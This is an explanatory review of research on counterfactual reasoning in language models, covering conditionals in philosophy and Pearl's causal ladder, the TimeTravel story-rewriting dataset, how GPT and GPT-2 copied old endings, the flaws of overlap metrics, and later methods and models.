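# Whether language models can reason counterfactually or only exploit frequent patterns in text

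## What is counterfactual reasoning, and how can it be tested in a language model?

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different. People do it whenever they assign blame, regret a decision or ask whether a treatment saved a patient. Researchers disagree about whether language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do it. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, which contain many familiar sequences of events. A model may therefore give a plausible answer to a "what if" question only because it has learned which events usually follow others.

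Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem with a short story in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. Pierre loves Halloween. He decides to be a vampire this year, so he gets a black cape and white face paint. If he had decided to be a werewolf instead, he would need something other than the cape, and Qin and colleagues suggest a brown sweater. He would still love Halloween, because that doesn't depend on which costume he picks.

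The supposition that Pierre chose the werewolf is a *counterfactual premise*, which is contrary to what happened or to what is true and from which the reasoner has to draw consequences. His love of Halloween illustrates *causal invariance*, meaning what stays the same under a counterfactual premise because the changed event does not cause it. A *minimal edit* is a rewriting that changes only what the premise requires. An ending in which Pierre skips Halloween to study for an exam might read well, but it would be a bad answer because choosing the werewolf would not cause him to stay home. Qin and colleagues therefore asked for minimal edits, which require a model to have some grasp of which parts of the story depend on the changed event.

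### Oswald and the nearest possible worlds

English grammar marks a difference between learning that something did not happen and supposing that it had not. Most people accept "if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because they know somebody shot Kennedy. Few accept "if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have", because people who don't believe in a second gunman think Kennedy would have lived. Philosophers call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive or counterfactual one. They usually credit the pair to Ernest Adams, but his 1970 examples were about whether Kennedy would be alive today, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* trace the familiar wording to David Lewis.

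Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, explains the contrast between the indicative and the subjunctive as two procedures. For the indicative, we keep Kennedy's death as a known fact and add that Oswald did not kill him. For the subjunctive, we roll history back, stop Oswald from firing and run events forward again, leaving open whether Kennedy dies. A language model may run the wrong procedure. *CoBe*, a test of counterfactual text editing from Columbia University (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues), uses the Oswald pair to argue that a model asked what follows from a changed fact can instead produce a scenario that is merely compatible with it.

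Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, used possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, to explain how a sentence about something that never happened can be true. A conditional is true if its "then" clause is true in the world where the "if" clause is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". Lewis developed a similar account, in which the "then" clause has to be true in all the nearest worlds, meaning those most similar overall to the actual one. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, recounts that Lewis's 1973 book opens with the example that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. On Lewis's reading, this means that they topple over in any state of affairs as much like ours as their having no tails permits. Similarly, Kennedy would have lived if Oswald had not shot him, because in the nearest worlds where Oswald doesn't shoot,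 no second gunman appears.

It is hard to say what makes one world "similar" to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the best-known objection, which Kit Fine raised in 1975. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles seems far more similar to ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity, but his ranking has trouble with another example. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. We judge that you would have won if you had bet. That judgment holds the result of the toss fixed, although Lewis's ranking gives single facts of that sort little or no weight. A natural explanation is that your bet has no effect on the coin, just as Pierre's costume has no effect on his love of Halloween.

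### The ladder of causation and the three steps

Pearl's account builds causes in from the start. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. To suppose that some variable X had taken the value x, we strike out the equation for X, write x in its place and leave the other equations alone. In symbols,

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

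where M is the original model, M_x is the model after this surgery and u stands for the background factors. The left side is the value Y would have had, and the right side tells us to read it off the altered model. Anything that does not depend on X keeps its value automatically, so causal invariance comes with the definition and needs no separate judgement of similarity.

In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) also argues on psychological grounds that people's ready agreement about counterfactuals would be odd if each person relied on a private sense of similarity across more worlds than a brain could hold. Pearl concedes elsewhere that the evidence on whether people reason with such models is mixed. Some philosophers also ask whether anyone can interpret the equations without already relying on counterfactuals.

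The same framework sorts causal questions into three levels, which Pearl calls the *ladder of causation*. The bottom level, seeing, is about which things go together, as in "What can we infer about a disease from a symptom?" The middle level, doing, is about the effects of actions, as in "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" The top level, imagining, is about what would have happened otherwise, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

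Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invented a drug to show how much the answers at different levels of the hierarchy can differ. It helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors try to give it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this made-up population only resistant people have that symptom. An onlooker sees 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, and concludes that the drug works. But if doctors gave it to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. Questions at the top level are about particular people, such as how many of those who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. Here the answer is about 2%. No experiment can measure this figure directly, because people who died untreated can no longer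 be given the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level don't determine the answers at higher levels unless one adds assumptions about the mechanisms.

Answering a top-level question takes three steps, which Pearl names abduction, action and prediction. The reasoner infers the background factors from what actually happened, changes only the event in question, and then predicts the result using the inferred background. In the Oswald example, this means taking into account the motorcade, the security arrangements and the absence of another shooter, supposing that Oswald did not shoot while leaving that background unchanged, and predicting what would have followed. Counterfactual questions are harder than questions about future actions because they require inferring the background. The LessWrong essay *What is a counterfactual?*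 explains this with a dice game. To say how the game would have gone after a different move, you have to know whether the player would have had the same roll or a new one.

### How a language model comes to an answer

Any ability a language model has to carry out these steps comes from training rather than explicit programming. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word or a missing word in a large body of text. GPT, the 2018 OpenAI model that Qin and colleagues tested, was pretrained on books, and its successor GPT-2 was pretrained on web pages. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples, such as the short everyday stories that Qin and colleagues used. A *zero-shot* test gives the model a task without training it on that task or showing it any examples, so whatever ability appears must come from earlier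 training.

Two later developments change what a test can measure. A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which models at first did because a prompt asked for it. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-2 had to write its werewolf story without this step, whereas a reasoning model can first list what caused what and work through the consequences. A failure in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model.

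### Two hypotheses and where they part

Qin and colleagues concluded that the models of their day "operate based primarily on frequent patterns in language". Under this *pattern-matching hypothesis*, a model's answers follow associations common in its training text rather than a representation of causes. The rival view is that the model has learned some representation of what causes what and uses it to answer.

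Two arguments suggest, before any test is run, that language models only match patterns. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that models learn only the factual side of each question because training data contain what happened and never what would have happened. Raghavan and colleagues cite the theorem about the ladder. Neither argument is conclusive. People also write down causes, report experiments and fill novels and court judgments with "if only", and the theorem explicitly allows for assumptions about mechanisms. Only tests can show whether models make use of all this.

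On easy questions, a model that reasons counterfactually and one that exploits frequent patterns should give the same answer, because the most common continuation is usually also the causally correct one. Questions about rare material separate the two hypotheses better. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while a model that relies on patterns specific to base 10 should do worse. They tested the fairly common bases 8 and 16 as well as the rarer 9 and 11. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes next in the new base.

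A lower score on an unfamiliar version of a task suggests that a model is matching patterns if the prompt states everything needed to answer and the unfamiliar version is no harder than the familiar one. A drop alone is not enough, because even a mechanic who understands car engines will do worse on ship turbines.

Changing a prompt's wording gives a different kind of evidence about whether a model represents causes. The model may instead rely on a *lexical cue*, a word in the prompt that makes an associated word more likely, whatever the sentence says. For example, "vampire" makes "cape" more likely even in a sentence about Pierre *not* dressing as a vampire. If a model represents causes, its answers should stay the same when the names and phrasing change but the causes do not. Raghavan and colleagues therefore put every request in three phrasings and compared the scores. Some small changes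 of wording should still affect the answer, and a model that treats "did not shoot" and "had not shot" alike has misunderstood the question.

The hypotheses differ most in what they predict about details that should stay unchanged. In one of Raghavan and colleagues' scenarios, a Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. If he had played music, the clouds should still have been there, since music does not affect them. A model that follows associations would tend to answer that the sky would have been clear, especially because the passage has just paired music with clear skies. Rare material and awkward phrasing can cause errors even in a model that reasons soundly, but a model that gives this answer is treating music as a cause of weather. The test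 also has to check that the model changes what should change. A model that copied Pierre's old ending word for word would keep every detail that should stay, but it would also keep the vampire's cape, which does not fit a werewolf.

### Four things that papers call counterfactual

Pierre's story is an example of counterfactual reasoning in the most natural sense of the word, in which somebody changes an event in a story or in history and asks what would have followed. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this sense, defining counterfactual questions as those of the form "What if I had done ... ?" and distinguishing them from questions about interventions. The model has to supply the causal knowledge itself, because a story seldom explains details such as why a vampire needs a cape. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended questions,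 where a good answer keeps to the premise and follows its consequences through several steps.

Other papers use "counterfactual" for a premise that contradicts known fact. For example, a model might be told that all fish live in trees and that a trout is a fish, then asked where a trout lives. Wu and colleagues did something similar with a set of logic problems, rewriting sensible premises so that they violated common sense. The difficulty is in following the prompt when it conflicts with *stored knowledge*, the facts a model learned in training. Such problems need not involve causes, and the trout problem requires only deduction.

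Wu and colleagues also call a *changed-rule task* counterfactual, because it is a familiar task given under unusual rules. Their examples include arithmetic in other bases and programming in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. These tasks involve no past event for the model to reconsider, so it does not have to infer background factors.

That step is central to the remaining sense of counterfactual reasoning, a formal query on a causal model. Researchers specify variables and the relations between them, so the right answer can be calculated. In the synthetic set-up of *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), for example, a model receives an observed pair of values, x and y, and has to predict what y would have been under a different x. Knowledge about the world, such as facts about Halloween, does not help with this task.

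The four kinds of task draw on different abilities, so success on one need not carry over to another. A model might solve formal queries by competent algebra and still wrongly conclude that Professor Vance's sky would have been clear, because there it has to work out which events are causally connected. Even within one kind of task, success on a simple test can reveal little about harder cases. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the stories in TimeTravel, the collection Qin and colleagues built, mostly run in a simple chain, often with a single character, so a good score there tells us little about how a model handles events with several interacting causes. They also caution that their own test covers only one specific kind of counterfactual reasoning. Failures do not transfer reliably either, since a model that adds incorrectly in base 9 may still correctly answer a question about what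 a werewolf would wear.

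## What did GPT and GPT-2 get right and wrong when rewriting stories?

The story about Pierre's change of costume is one of thousands in TimeTravel, a dataset that Qin and colleagues used to test GPT and GPT-2 in 2019. Each story has five sentences. The first sets the scene, the second adds a circumstance, and the last three describe what happens as a result. The second sentence is then replaced with a counterfactual premise that contradicts it, and the model has to rewrite the last three sentences to fit, with minimal edits.

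Qin and colleagues made models write instead of choosing between ready-made answers because, in earlier multiple-choice tests, models had often found the right answer through quirks in the data. They hoped that a model would have to learn how the situation works in order to write out the consequences itself. But the rewriting task also had a shortcut, which was to copy the old ending.

### How people made the TimeTravel stories

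The original stories came from ROCStories, a collection of about 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life written by crowdworkers. Qin and colleagues hired one group of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write new second sentences, for 24 cents each. Each new sentence had to stay on the topic of the old one, allow a sensible story after the opening sentence, and make at least one sentence of the old ending wrong. A separate group, paid 36 cents a story, then edited the ending as little as they could to fit the new sentence. They also checked the new sentence, and if it broke the rules, they rewrote it and someone else edited the ending.

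In one story, Ana wants her newborn daughter's ears pierced. She takes the baby to a studio, puts in tiny diamond studs and loves the earrings. In the changed version, Ana dislikes the idea of piercing. The worker who edited the ending had Ana skip the studio and put little diamond stickers on the baby's ears, and she loves the fake earrings. The piercing had to be removed because it depended on Ana's wish, but she could still love the earrings because the new sentence gave her no reason to dislike them.

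The workers wrote 29,849 new endings, of which 16,752 are for training, 5,613 for adjusting models during development, and 7,484 for the final test. The test has 1,871 stories with four new endings each. TimeTravel also has 80,115 changed second sentences without a new ending.

The test stories have several endings because people disagree about what a counterfactual premise changes. In a sample record from *Dataset and code for "Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation"*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes that accompany the data, Neil visits Limerick. He sees a beautiful sight, the River Shannon, and agrees with the locals about it. In the changed version, Limerick is the ugliest city he has ever seen. One worker made the river small and lonely to match. Another only added "However" before the old ending. A near-copy like this can be reasonable, since an ugly city can have a lovely river.

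### Five ways of training the models

Qin and colleagues used five training regimes on three pretrained models: GPT, GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 medium. The regimes differ in what the model learned to predict and what it received when tested. In the table below, S is the whole original story, s₁ is its opening sentence, s₂′ is the changed second sentence, e is the old ending and e′ is a worker's edited ending. Training adjusts the model to maximize each objective, which is the logarithm of a probability.

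| Regime | Training objective | Input at test time | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | s₁, s₂′ | all three |
| Fine-tuned | log p(S) | s₁, s₂′ | all three |
| Fine-tuned with counterfactual sentences | log p(S) + log p(s₂′ given s₁) | s₁, s₂′ | all three |
| Reconstruction with counterfactual sentences | log p(e given S, s₁ and a blank) + log p(s₂′ given s₁) | S, s₁, s₂′ | GPT-2 small and medium |
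| Supervised | log p(e′ given S, s₁, s₂′) | S, s₁, s₂′ | all three |

The zero-shot models relied only on their pretraining. Fine-tuning on ROCStories taught a model the style of these short stories, and adding the counterfactual sentences showed it many more ways a story might begin. None of these models received the original ending, and each continued the story from two opening sentences.

A model can't edit an ending it hasn't been given, so Qin and colleagues added the reconstruction regime. In training, the model received the original story, then the opening sentence again, then a blank in place of the second sentence, and had to produce the old ending. At test time, the changed sentence replaced the blank. But the original story included the old ending, so the model could get a perfect training score by copying it from the input.

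Only the supervised models were trained on endings that people had edited. They received the original story and the new beginning, and learned to predict the edited ending.

### How people rated the new endings

Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 endings from each of the 14 models, and 100 endings by people for the same stories. Two workers judged each ending on a 3-point scale. They said whether it kept to the details of the opening sentence, whether its plot was relevant to the plot of the old ending, and whether it respected the change in the second sentence. Their agreement was 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Qin and colleagues call this moderate. These are the average ratings for GPT-2 medium and for people:

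| | Keeps opening details | Keeps the plot | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.435 | 1.615 | 2.045 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.580 | 1.790 | 2.070 |
| Fine-tuned with counterfactual sentences | 2.395 | 1.650 | 1.945 |
| Reconstruction | 2.780 | 2.595 | 1.660 |
| Supervised | 2.750 | 2.620 | 1.820 |
| People | 2.830 | 2.545 | 2.520 |

After training on 16,752 worked examples, the supervised model kept the plot far better than the same model with no training on the task, but its rewrites were less consistent with the change. Only people did well on both. The highest rating for consistency with the change among the 14 models was 2.070, and the highest among those that kept the plot at all well was 1.820.

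People also kept slightly less of the old plot than the supervised models did. They were right to, because part of that plot depends on the old second sentence and should change when that sentence does.

The largest model, GPT-2 medium, got the best rating for respecting the change in every regime. Fine-tuning on ROCStories raised the smaller models' ratings a lot, from 1.555 to 2.005 for GPT and from 1.475 to 1.895 for GPT-2 small, but barely changed GPT-2 medium's. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because each average comes from 200 ratings by people who agreed only moderately, and Qin and colleagues gave no error bars.

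In a further round, workers compared pairs of endings and chose the better one. When judging how well the endings respected the change, they preferred the zero-shot GPT-2 medium in 33.5% of pairs and the supervised one in 26.5%, and rated the two equally good in 5%. Qin and colleagues didn't report how often workers rated the two "equally bad", but subtraction gives 35%, so neither model produced an acceptable ending for about a third of the stories. The same subtraction gives 23% for the supervised model against people. Even the human endings evidently failed to satisfy the raters fairly often, so a perfect score wasn't realistic.

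### What the copying looked like

Rob is playing in his middle school soccer team's first game of the season. He trips over another player, who gets angry. Rob apologises, stays calm and plays the best game of his life. In the changed version, Rob starts learning the guitar after graduating from middle school.

In the zero-shot GPT-2 medium's ending, Rob played in bands, went on tour and became a gifted songwriter. This follows well enough from taking up the guitar, but keeps nothing of the old ending. In the supervised model's ending, Rob "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song". The other person was mad, Rob apologised and kept his composure, and he "ended up playing the best song of his life". The model kept the old sentences almost intact but replaced the sporting words with musical ones. The new ending doesn't make clear who the other person is or why anyone would be angry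 that Rob tripped.

Another story shows the splicing more plainly. The narrator calls Carly to ask her out, gets her voicemail and texts her that they should talk soon. In the changed version, Carly answers and says that they should just stay friends, which makes the narrator sad. The supervised model then had the narrator text her that "we should just stay friends soon". It had copied a phrase from the new sentence into the old one but kept the original "soon". The narrator then tells Carly that he likes her, as in the original.

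Rob's story is hard to edit lightly. A collision on a soccer field has no obvious counterpart in a guitar lesson, and a sensible writer would probably throw most of the ending away. But GPT-2 also failed on easier edits. Hao, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Sketch and Customize*, trained a supervised GPT-2 in the same way and gave it a story about a scavenger hunt at a school, where the players go from classroom to classroom looking for clues. In the changed version, the hunt takes place in the woods. The human editor only needed to replace the classrooms with trees, but the model copied the old ending word for word.

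The reconstruction model copied even more. *Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study with the same lead author, found that the model had repeated the old ending word for word in 84% of the cases examined. We would expect this from its training objective.

### Why overlap scores favour the wrong endings

Researchers usually score generated text automatically because having people rate every ending is slow and expensive. BLEU, the most common score, counts how many short runs of words in the model's text also appear in reference texts written by people. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's text and a reference text, even if other words come between them.

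The endings people wrote for this task share most of their words with the old ending, so a model that ignores the changed sentence and copies the old ending will overlap heavily with the reference endings. Qin and colleagues found that supervised GPT had a BLEU score of 80, while human-written endings scored 65. People scored lower because they make edits, and two people seldom choose the same words. Zero-shot GPT-2 medium, which respected the change better than any supervised model, scored 1.5.

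Qin and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's ratings for 800 endings, 300 written by people and 100 by each of the five versions of GPT-2 medium. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rise and fall together exactly, and a negative correlation means higher scores tend to go with lower ratings. BLEU had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings for keeping the plot, but −0.18 with ratings for respecting the change. For ROUGE-L, the vales were 0.75 and −0.14. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, correlated positively with ratings for respecting the change, but only at 0.11, and it gave nearly all the models about the same score.

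The correlation is probably negative partly because of which models were compared. Three of the five versions had no access to the old ending, so their BLEU scores were close to zero however well they respected the change. The other two had very high BLEU scores and poor ratings. Mixing these groups produces a negative correlation even if BLEU and the ratings are not negatively correlated within each group. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) tested BLEU on a different set of endings and found a correlation of *plus* 0.26 with people's ratings of how well an ending fits the new beginning. It is safer to conclude that a high BLEU score is little guide to whether a model has understood the change.

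Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether an ending fits its beginning, and applied it to Qin and colleagues' models. Zero-shot GPT-2 medium scored 54, the supervised version 35, the reconstruction version 18, and people 81, which matches the pattern in the workers' ratings. The classifier can make mistakes and was trained on TimeTravel, but its scores suggest that the result wasn't due to which workers did the rating.

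One repair is to subtract the credit that a model gets for copying. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, defined

Δ = M(y, e′) − M(y, e)

where M is any similarity score, y is the model's ending, e′ is a person's edited ending and e is the old one. If the model copies the old ending exactly, then y is the same as e, and Δ is negative because no text resembles the old ending more than the old ending itself. A model could also raise Δ by wandering away from the old ending for no reason, so Girard and Piccardi add M(y, e′) back in to reward closeness to what a person wrote.

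### Do the results show reliance on frequent patterns?

Qin and colleagues say in their introduction that the models rely mainly on frequent patterns in text. Their conclusion makes a milder claim, that the models show promise but generally have difficulty rewriting the consequences of a change with full consistency. The ratings support the milder claim well. None of the 14 models came close to people at respecting the change and keeping the plot together, and training on more than 16,000 example rewrites did not solve the problem. The evidence is much weaker for the claim about frequent patterns, which is an explanation of why the models failed.

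Qin and colleagues did not measure how often sequences of events appear in text, so they could not compare common sequences with rare ones. Somebody taking up the guitar and joining a band is surely more common in books and web pages than somebody putting diamond stickers on a baby. Testing the stronger statement would require estimating how common such sequences are and checking whether the ratings rise with frequency, as later researchers have done for arithmetic and other tasks.

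The closest thing to such a test in the study is the effect of training on text similar to the stories. GPT, which was trained on books, was mostly better at making its rewrites fit the change than GPT-2 small, which was trained on web pages, and both improved sharply after fine-tuning on ROCStories. The pattern-matching hypothesis predicts these results, but they are weak evidence for it, because a person who understands causes also writes better stories after reading a few in the same genre.

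#### The models that never received the old ending

Nine of the 14 models received only the opening sentence and the changed second sentence, so they could not make minimal edits to the rest of the original story. Zero-shot GPT-2 medium could have had Rob apologise to somebody and keep his composure only by luck. The plot ratings of these nine models, between 1.3 and 1.8, measure how closely a new story happened to resemble one the model had not read, not whether the model could identify which events depended on the change.

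These models also could not take the first of Pearl's three steps, because they did not receive the original story about soccer. They only continued a story about a boy who learns the guitar. Their fairly good ratings for respecting the change are weak evidence for causal understanding, because a model would associate guitars with bands whether it could reason counterfactually or only exploit frequent patterns in text. Their poor plot ratings are also weak evidence against causal understanding, since the models had no access to the original plot.

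Qin and colleagues could have put the old story in the prompt of a zero-shot model as well. This might not have helped much, since GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions and might not have treated the old ending as something to revise. *Back to the Future* used the same pretrained GPT-2 and left its weights unchanged, but repeatedly adjusted the text towards the old ending during writing. Raters found that only this method consistently balanced fitting the change with keeping the old ending. In one story, Tara orders a shirt online instead of going to the mall. In the new ending, the shop sends it to her, and she still looks forward to wearing it. GPT-2 seemed less capable in 2019 partly because it had no access to the old ending.

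#### The models that learned to copy

The five reconstruction and supervised models received the old ending, so their failures are more direct evidence about causal invariance. The reconstruction models' failures are easy to explain because they were trained to copy, but the supervised models' failures are more interesting, since those models trained on correct answers.

Hao and colleagues compared the old and edited endings in TimeTravel and found that about four words stay the same for every one that has to change. The supervised objective adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in the edited ending, with equal weight on each. A model can thus get most of the words right by learning to repeat the old ending, without using the changed sentence at all. Working out which fifth of the words to change, and what to replace them with, takes far more learning and improves fewer words. *Back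 to the Future* says supervised models "optimize the easier of the two goals", which here is repeating the old ending.

The sampling temperature probably made this worse. Qin and colleagues used 0.7, which makes a model's likelier words even likelier. Suppose a model gives the old word an 80% chance and divides the other 20% evenly among ten substitutes. At this temperature, it will write the old word about 95% of the time. Its output would therefore look like copying even if the model had partly recognized that the word should change.

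Qin and colleagues can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the objective does not favour copying over correct editing. A model that could identify which words to change would assign the workers' endings a higher probability than a copier does, and would get a better training score. A model ends up copying only if it fails to learn something better. On this view, the supervised models' behaviour does reveal a weakness, because after thousands of examples GPT-2 had still not learned to separate what depends on the change from what doesn't.

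Hao and colleagues produced some evidence on whether that limit comes from the model or the training. They used BERT, another pretrained model of the period, to mark the words in the old ending that clashed with the changed sentence, and then used GPT-2 to fill the gaps. When training gave equal weight to mistakes on all words, BERT found 33% of the words that had to change. When mistakes on those words counted four times as much, it found 68%, and the final endings' rating for respecting the change rose from 1.668 to 2.130. The same raters gave 1.985 to a supervised GPT-2 like Qin and colleagues' and 2.217 to people. Both versions used the same pretrained models and stories, so the improvement came from how the training weighted mistakes. However, the rating for keeping the plot fell from 2.425 to 2.120.

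BERT also did better than guessing. About 41% of the words it marked needed changing, against roughly 20% of words picked at random. But it could have done this without any grasp of causes. In one story, Mary goes to a florist instead of a park, so she can no longer smell flowers growing in a field. A system can mark "field" as out of place simply because the word appears more often with parks than with florists. TimeTravel offers few chances to distinguish this kind of word association from causal reasoning, because in everyday stories the words associated with an event usually also describe its effects.

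A recent experiment gives further reason to doubt that models copy the old ending because they can't work out what the change implies. Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, fine-tuned three modern models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TimeTravel's edited endings. In one test story Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates, and in the changed version her plane crashes into the ocean, killing everyone on board. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 wrote that they never made it to Paris. After fine-tuning, it repeated the old ending, in which they go shopping and see historical sites, and Kimmy is very excited. Ratings for logic fell from 2.735 to 2.320 for Llama, from 2.762 to 2.295 for Olmo 3, and very slightly for Qwen 3, while all three models' overlap with the human endings rose. These ratings came from another language model, whose logic ratings matched people's only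 loosely. The fine-tuned models did score better on keeping the structure of the original story.

Before its extra training on TimeTravel, Llama gave a sensible ending to a story in which a plane crash would stop Kimmy from going shopping. After the training, it no longer did. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when all three supervised models produced endings that fit the change less well than those from the same models after plain fine-tuning on stories. One GPT-2 had Rob trip over a guitar, which may mean it could not predict what follows from taking up music, but the zero-shot GPT-2 medium had put him in a band.

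## How well do newer models handle changed stories and "what if" questions?

GPT-2 rewrote stories badly partly because of how researchers had trained and prompted it, so two teams looked for ways to get better rewrites from it without further training. Other researchers have since tested newer models on TimeTravel's stories, and two benchmarks from 2026 contain harder tasks. The best models failed almost half the time on one of these benchmarks, but some of those failures may come from interpreting the request differently rather than from bad reasoning.

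### Better rewrites from GPT-2 without retraining

GPT-2 writes from left to right, and each word depends only on the words before it. This makes it difficult to steer a new ending towards an old one. The method from *Back to the Future*, called DeLorean, gets around this by not committing to particular words at first. For each position in the ending, it keeps a score for every word in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a higher score makes a word more likely. It then goes through these steps:

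1. GPT-2 continues the story from the opening sentence and the changed second sentence, which gives the starting scores.
2. In the backward pass, DeLorean measures how far the scores are from the old ending and moves them towards it.
3. In the forward pass, GPT-2 goes through the ending from left to right and computes fresh scores that suit the new beginning. DeLorean mixes these with the scores from the backward pass.
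4. DeLorean samples an ending from the mixed scores, then repeats the two passes several times and keeps one candidate from each round.
5. BERT, which learned in pretraining to judge whether one sentence follows another, picks the candidate whose sentences fit best with the new beginning and with each other.

If ỹₙ stands for the scores at position n, the backward pass and the mixing are

ỹₙ(backward) = ỹₙ − λ∇L

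ỹₙ(mixed) = γ · ỹₙ(forward) + (1 − γ) · ỹₙ(backward)

where L is the distance from the old ending, ∇L is the direction in which that distance grows fastest, λ is the size of the step, and γ is the weight given to GPT-2's own continuation. An old word tends to survive if GPT-2 finds it fairly likely after the new beginning, and to give way if GPT-2 strongly prefers another. In one story, Zeke dresses up as a skeleton for a Halloween party. In the changed version the party has a *Game of Thrones* theme, and DeLorean has Zeke dress up like a Stark, one of the families in that series.

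DeLorean kept much more of the old endings than ordinary zero-shot GPT-2 did, with a BLEU score of 21.4 compared with 1.7. Raters used a four-point scale to judge how well the endings fit the new beginning and how lightly they edited the old ending. On average, DeLorean's endings fit slightly less well than those from zero-shot GPT-2 with BERT used to select its outputs (1.66 compared with 1.80), but they edited the old ending more lightly (1.54 compared with 1.25). When raters compared DeLorean's endings with those of the supervised GPT-2, they preferred DeLorean's fit in 25% of pairs and the supervised model's in 17%, with no preference in the rest. They preferred human endings to DeLorean's by 61% to 10%.

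Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021. Their method, EDUCAT, starts from the old ending and changes it a word at a time:

1. EDUCAT looks for conflicts. For each word in the current ending, GPT-2 calculates how likely the word is after the old beginning and after the new one. The more the old beginning favours a word, the more likely EDUCAT is to edit there.
2. It proposes to replace the word, delete it or insert another, with equal chances. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, suggests 100 words that could fill the gap, and EDUCAT draws one of them.
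3. It scores the edited ending by multiplying two quantities. One is the ending's probability after the new beginning, which rewards fluent text. The other is P(ending | new beginning) / P(ending | old beginning), which rewards endings that suit the change.
4. It accepts or rejects the edit. Edits that raise the score usually stay. Some that lower it stay too, so that the process doesn't get stuck, but this becomes rarer. Leaving aside a correction for how easily an edit can be reversed, one that halves the score has a one-in-two chance of surviving at the start and about a one-in-six chance near the end.
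5. After 100 rounds, EDUCAT returns the best ending it has found.

In a story about Kelly and a Mario game, the changed sentence says she never beat the game. A good edit still has her play every level up to the last. The only changes are that she "never" beats that level instead of "finally" beating it, and that she is sad instead of happy.

Raters thought EDUCAT made lighter edits than DeLorean in 64% of pairs and heavier edits in 9%. They also thought its endings fit the new beginning better, by 45% to 23%. Chen and colleagues' classifier, however, scored DeLorean higher on fit, by 51 to 32. Chen and colleagues suggest that people readily imagine a link between two events, so a small edit can be enough to make a story work for a human reader. Raters still preferred endings written by people to EDUCAT's on fit, by 64% to 12%.

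Chen and colleagues describe EDUCAT in causal terms, but its calculations need little causal knowledge. They assume that the opening sentence is the only shared background that matters, which reduces the effect of changing an event to an ordinary conditional probability. GPT-2 estimates that probability from how well the words go together. Removing both steps meant to capture causes, the conflict detection and the ratio in step 3, lowered a combined score for fit and light editing only from 37.3 to 34.6, while people's endings scored 71.8. EDUCAT shows that a program can produce better rewrites through careful use of associations learned from text, so a good rewrite of a TimeTravel story is weak evidence that a model represents causes.

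### Newer models on the same stories

Girard and Piccardi tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on TimeTravel's stories and compared their endings with those of BART, a model of only 0.4 billion parameters that they had trained on people's edited endings. BART's endings overlapped most with the human ones, with a ROUGE-L score of about 61, against 47 for GPT-4o without examples. Gemini scored 22 without examples and 51 when the prompt included a similar story with its solution.

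One of the stories shows why BART's lead means little. Julie originally scores the goal that wins a soccer match, but in the changed version she watches from the stands. Without an example to follow, GPT-4o wrote that her team won while she cheered, "ecstatic for her teammates' victory". With a similar solved story in its prompt, it wrote that Ashley passed her the ball and that her shot went just wide, which makes no sense if she is in the stands. Yet this second ending had a ROUGE-L score of 67, compared with 58 for the first, because it repeated more of the old wording. Girard and Piccardi also criticize GPT-4o for embellishing its endings. Embellishment breaks the rule about minimal edits, but a model can embellish an ending and still understand what follows from the change.

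Liu and colleagues avoided the overlap problem by having Gemini 3 Flash rate endings from 1 to 3 on whether the story was free of contradictions, whether its events were connected, and whether it was as complete as the original. The overall rating was the lowest of the three, since failing on one count makes a story bad. People's endings averaged 2.81. Among small models prompted without examples, Olmo 3 averaged 2.22, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.08 and Qwen 3 averaged 1.94. Olmo and Llama scored within 0.15 points of people on avoiding contradictions but were further behind on completeness. Adding examples to the prompt made no consistent difference.

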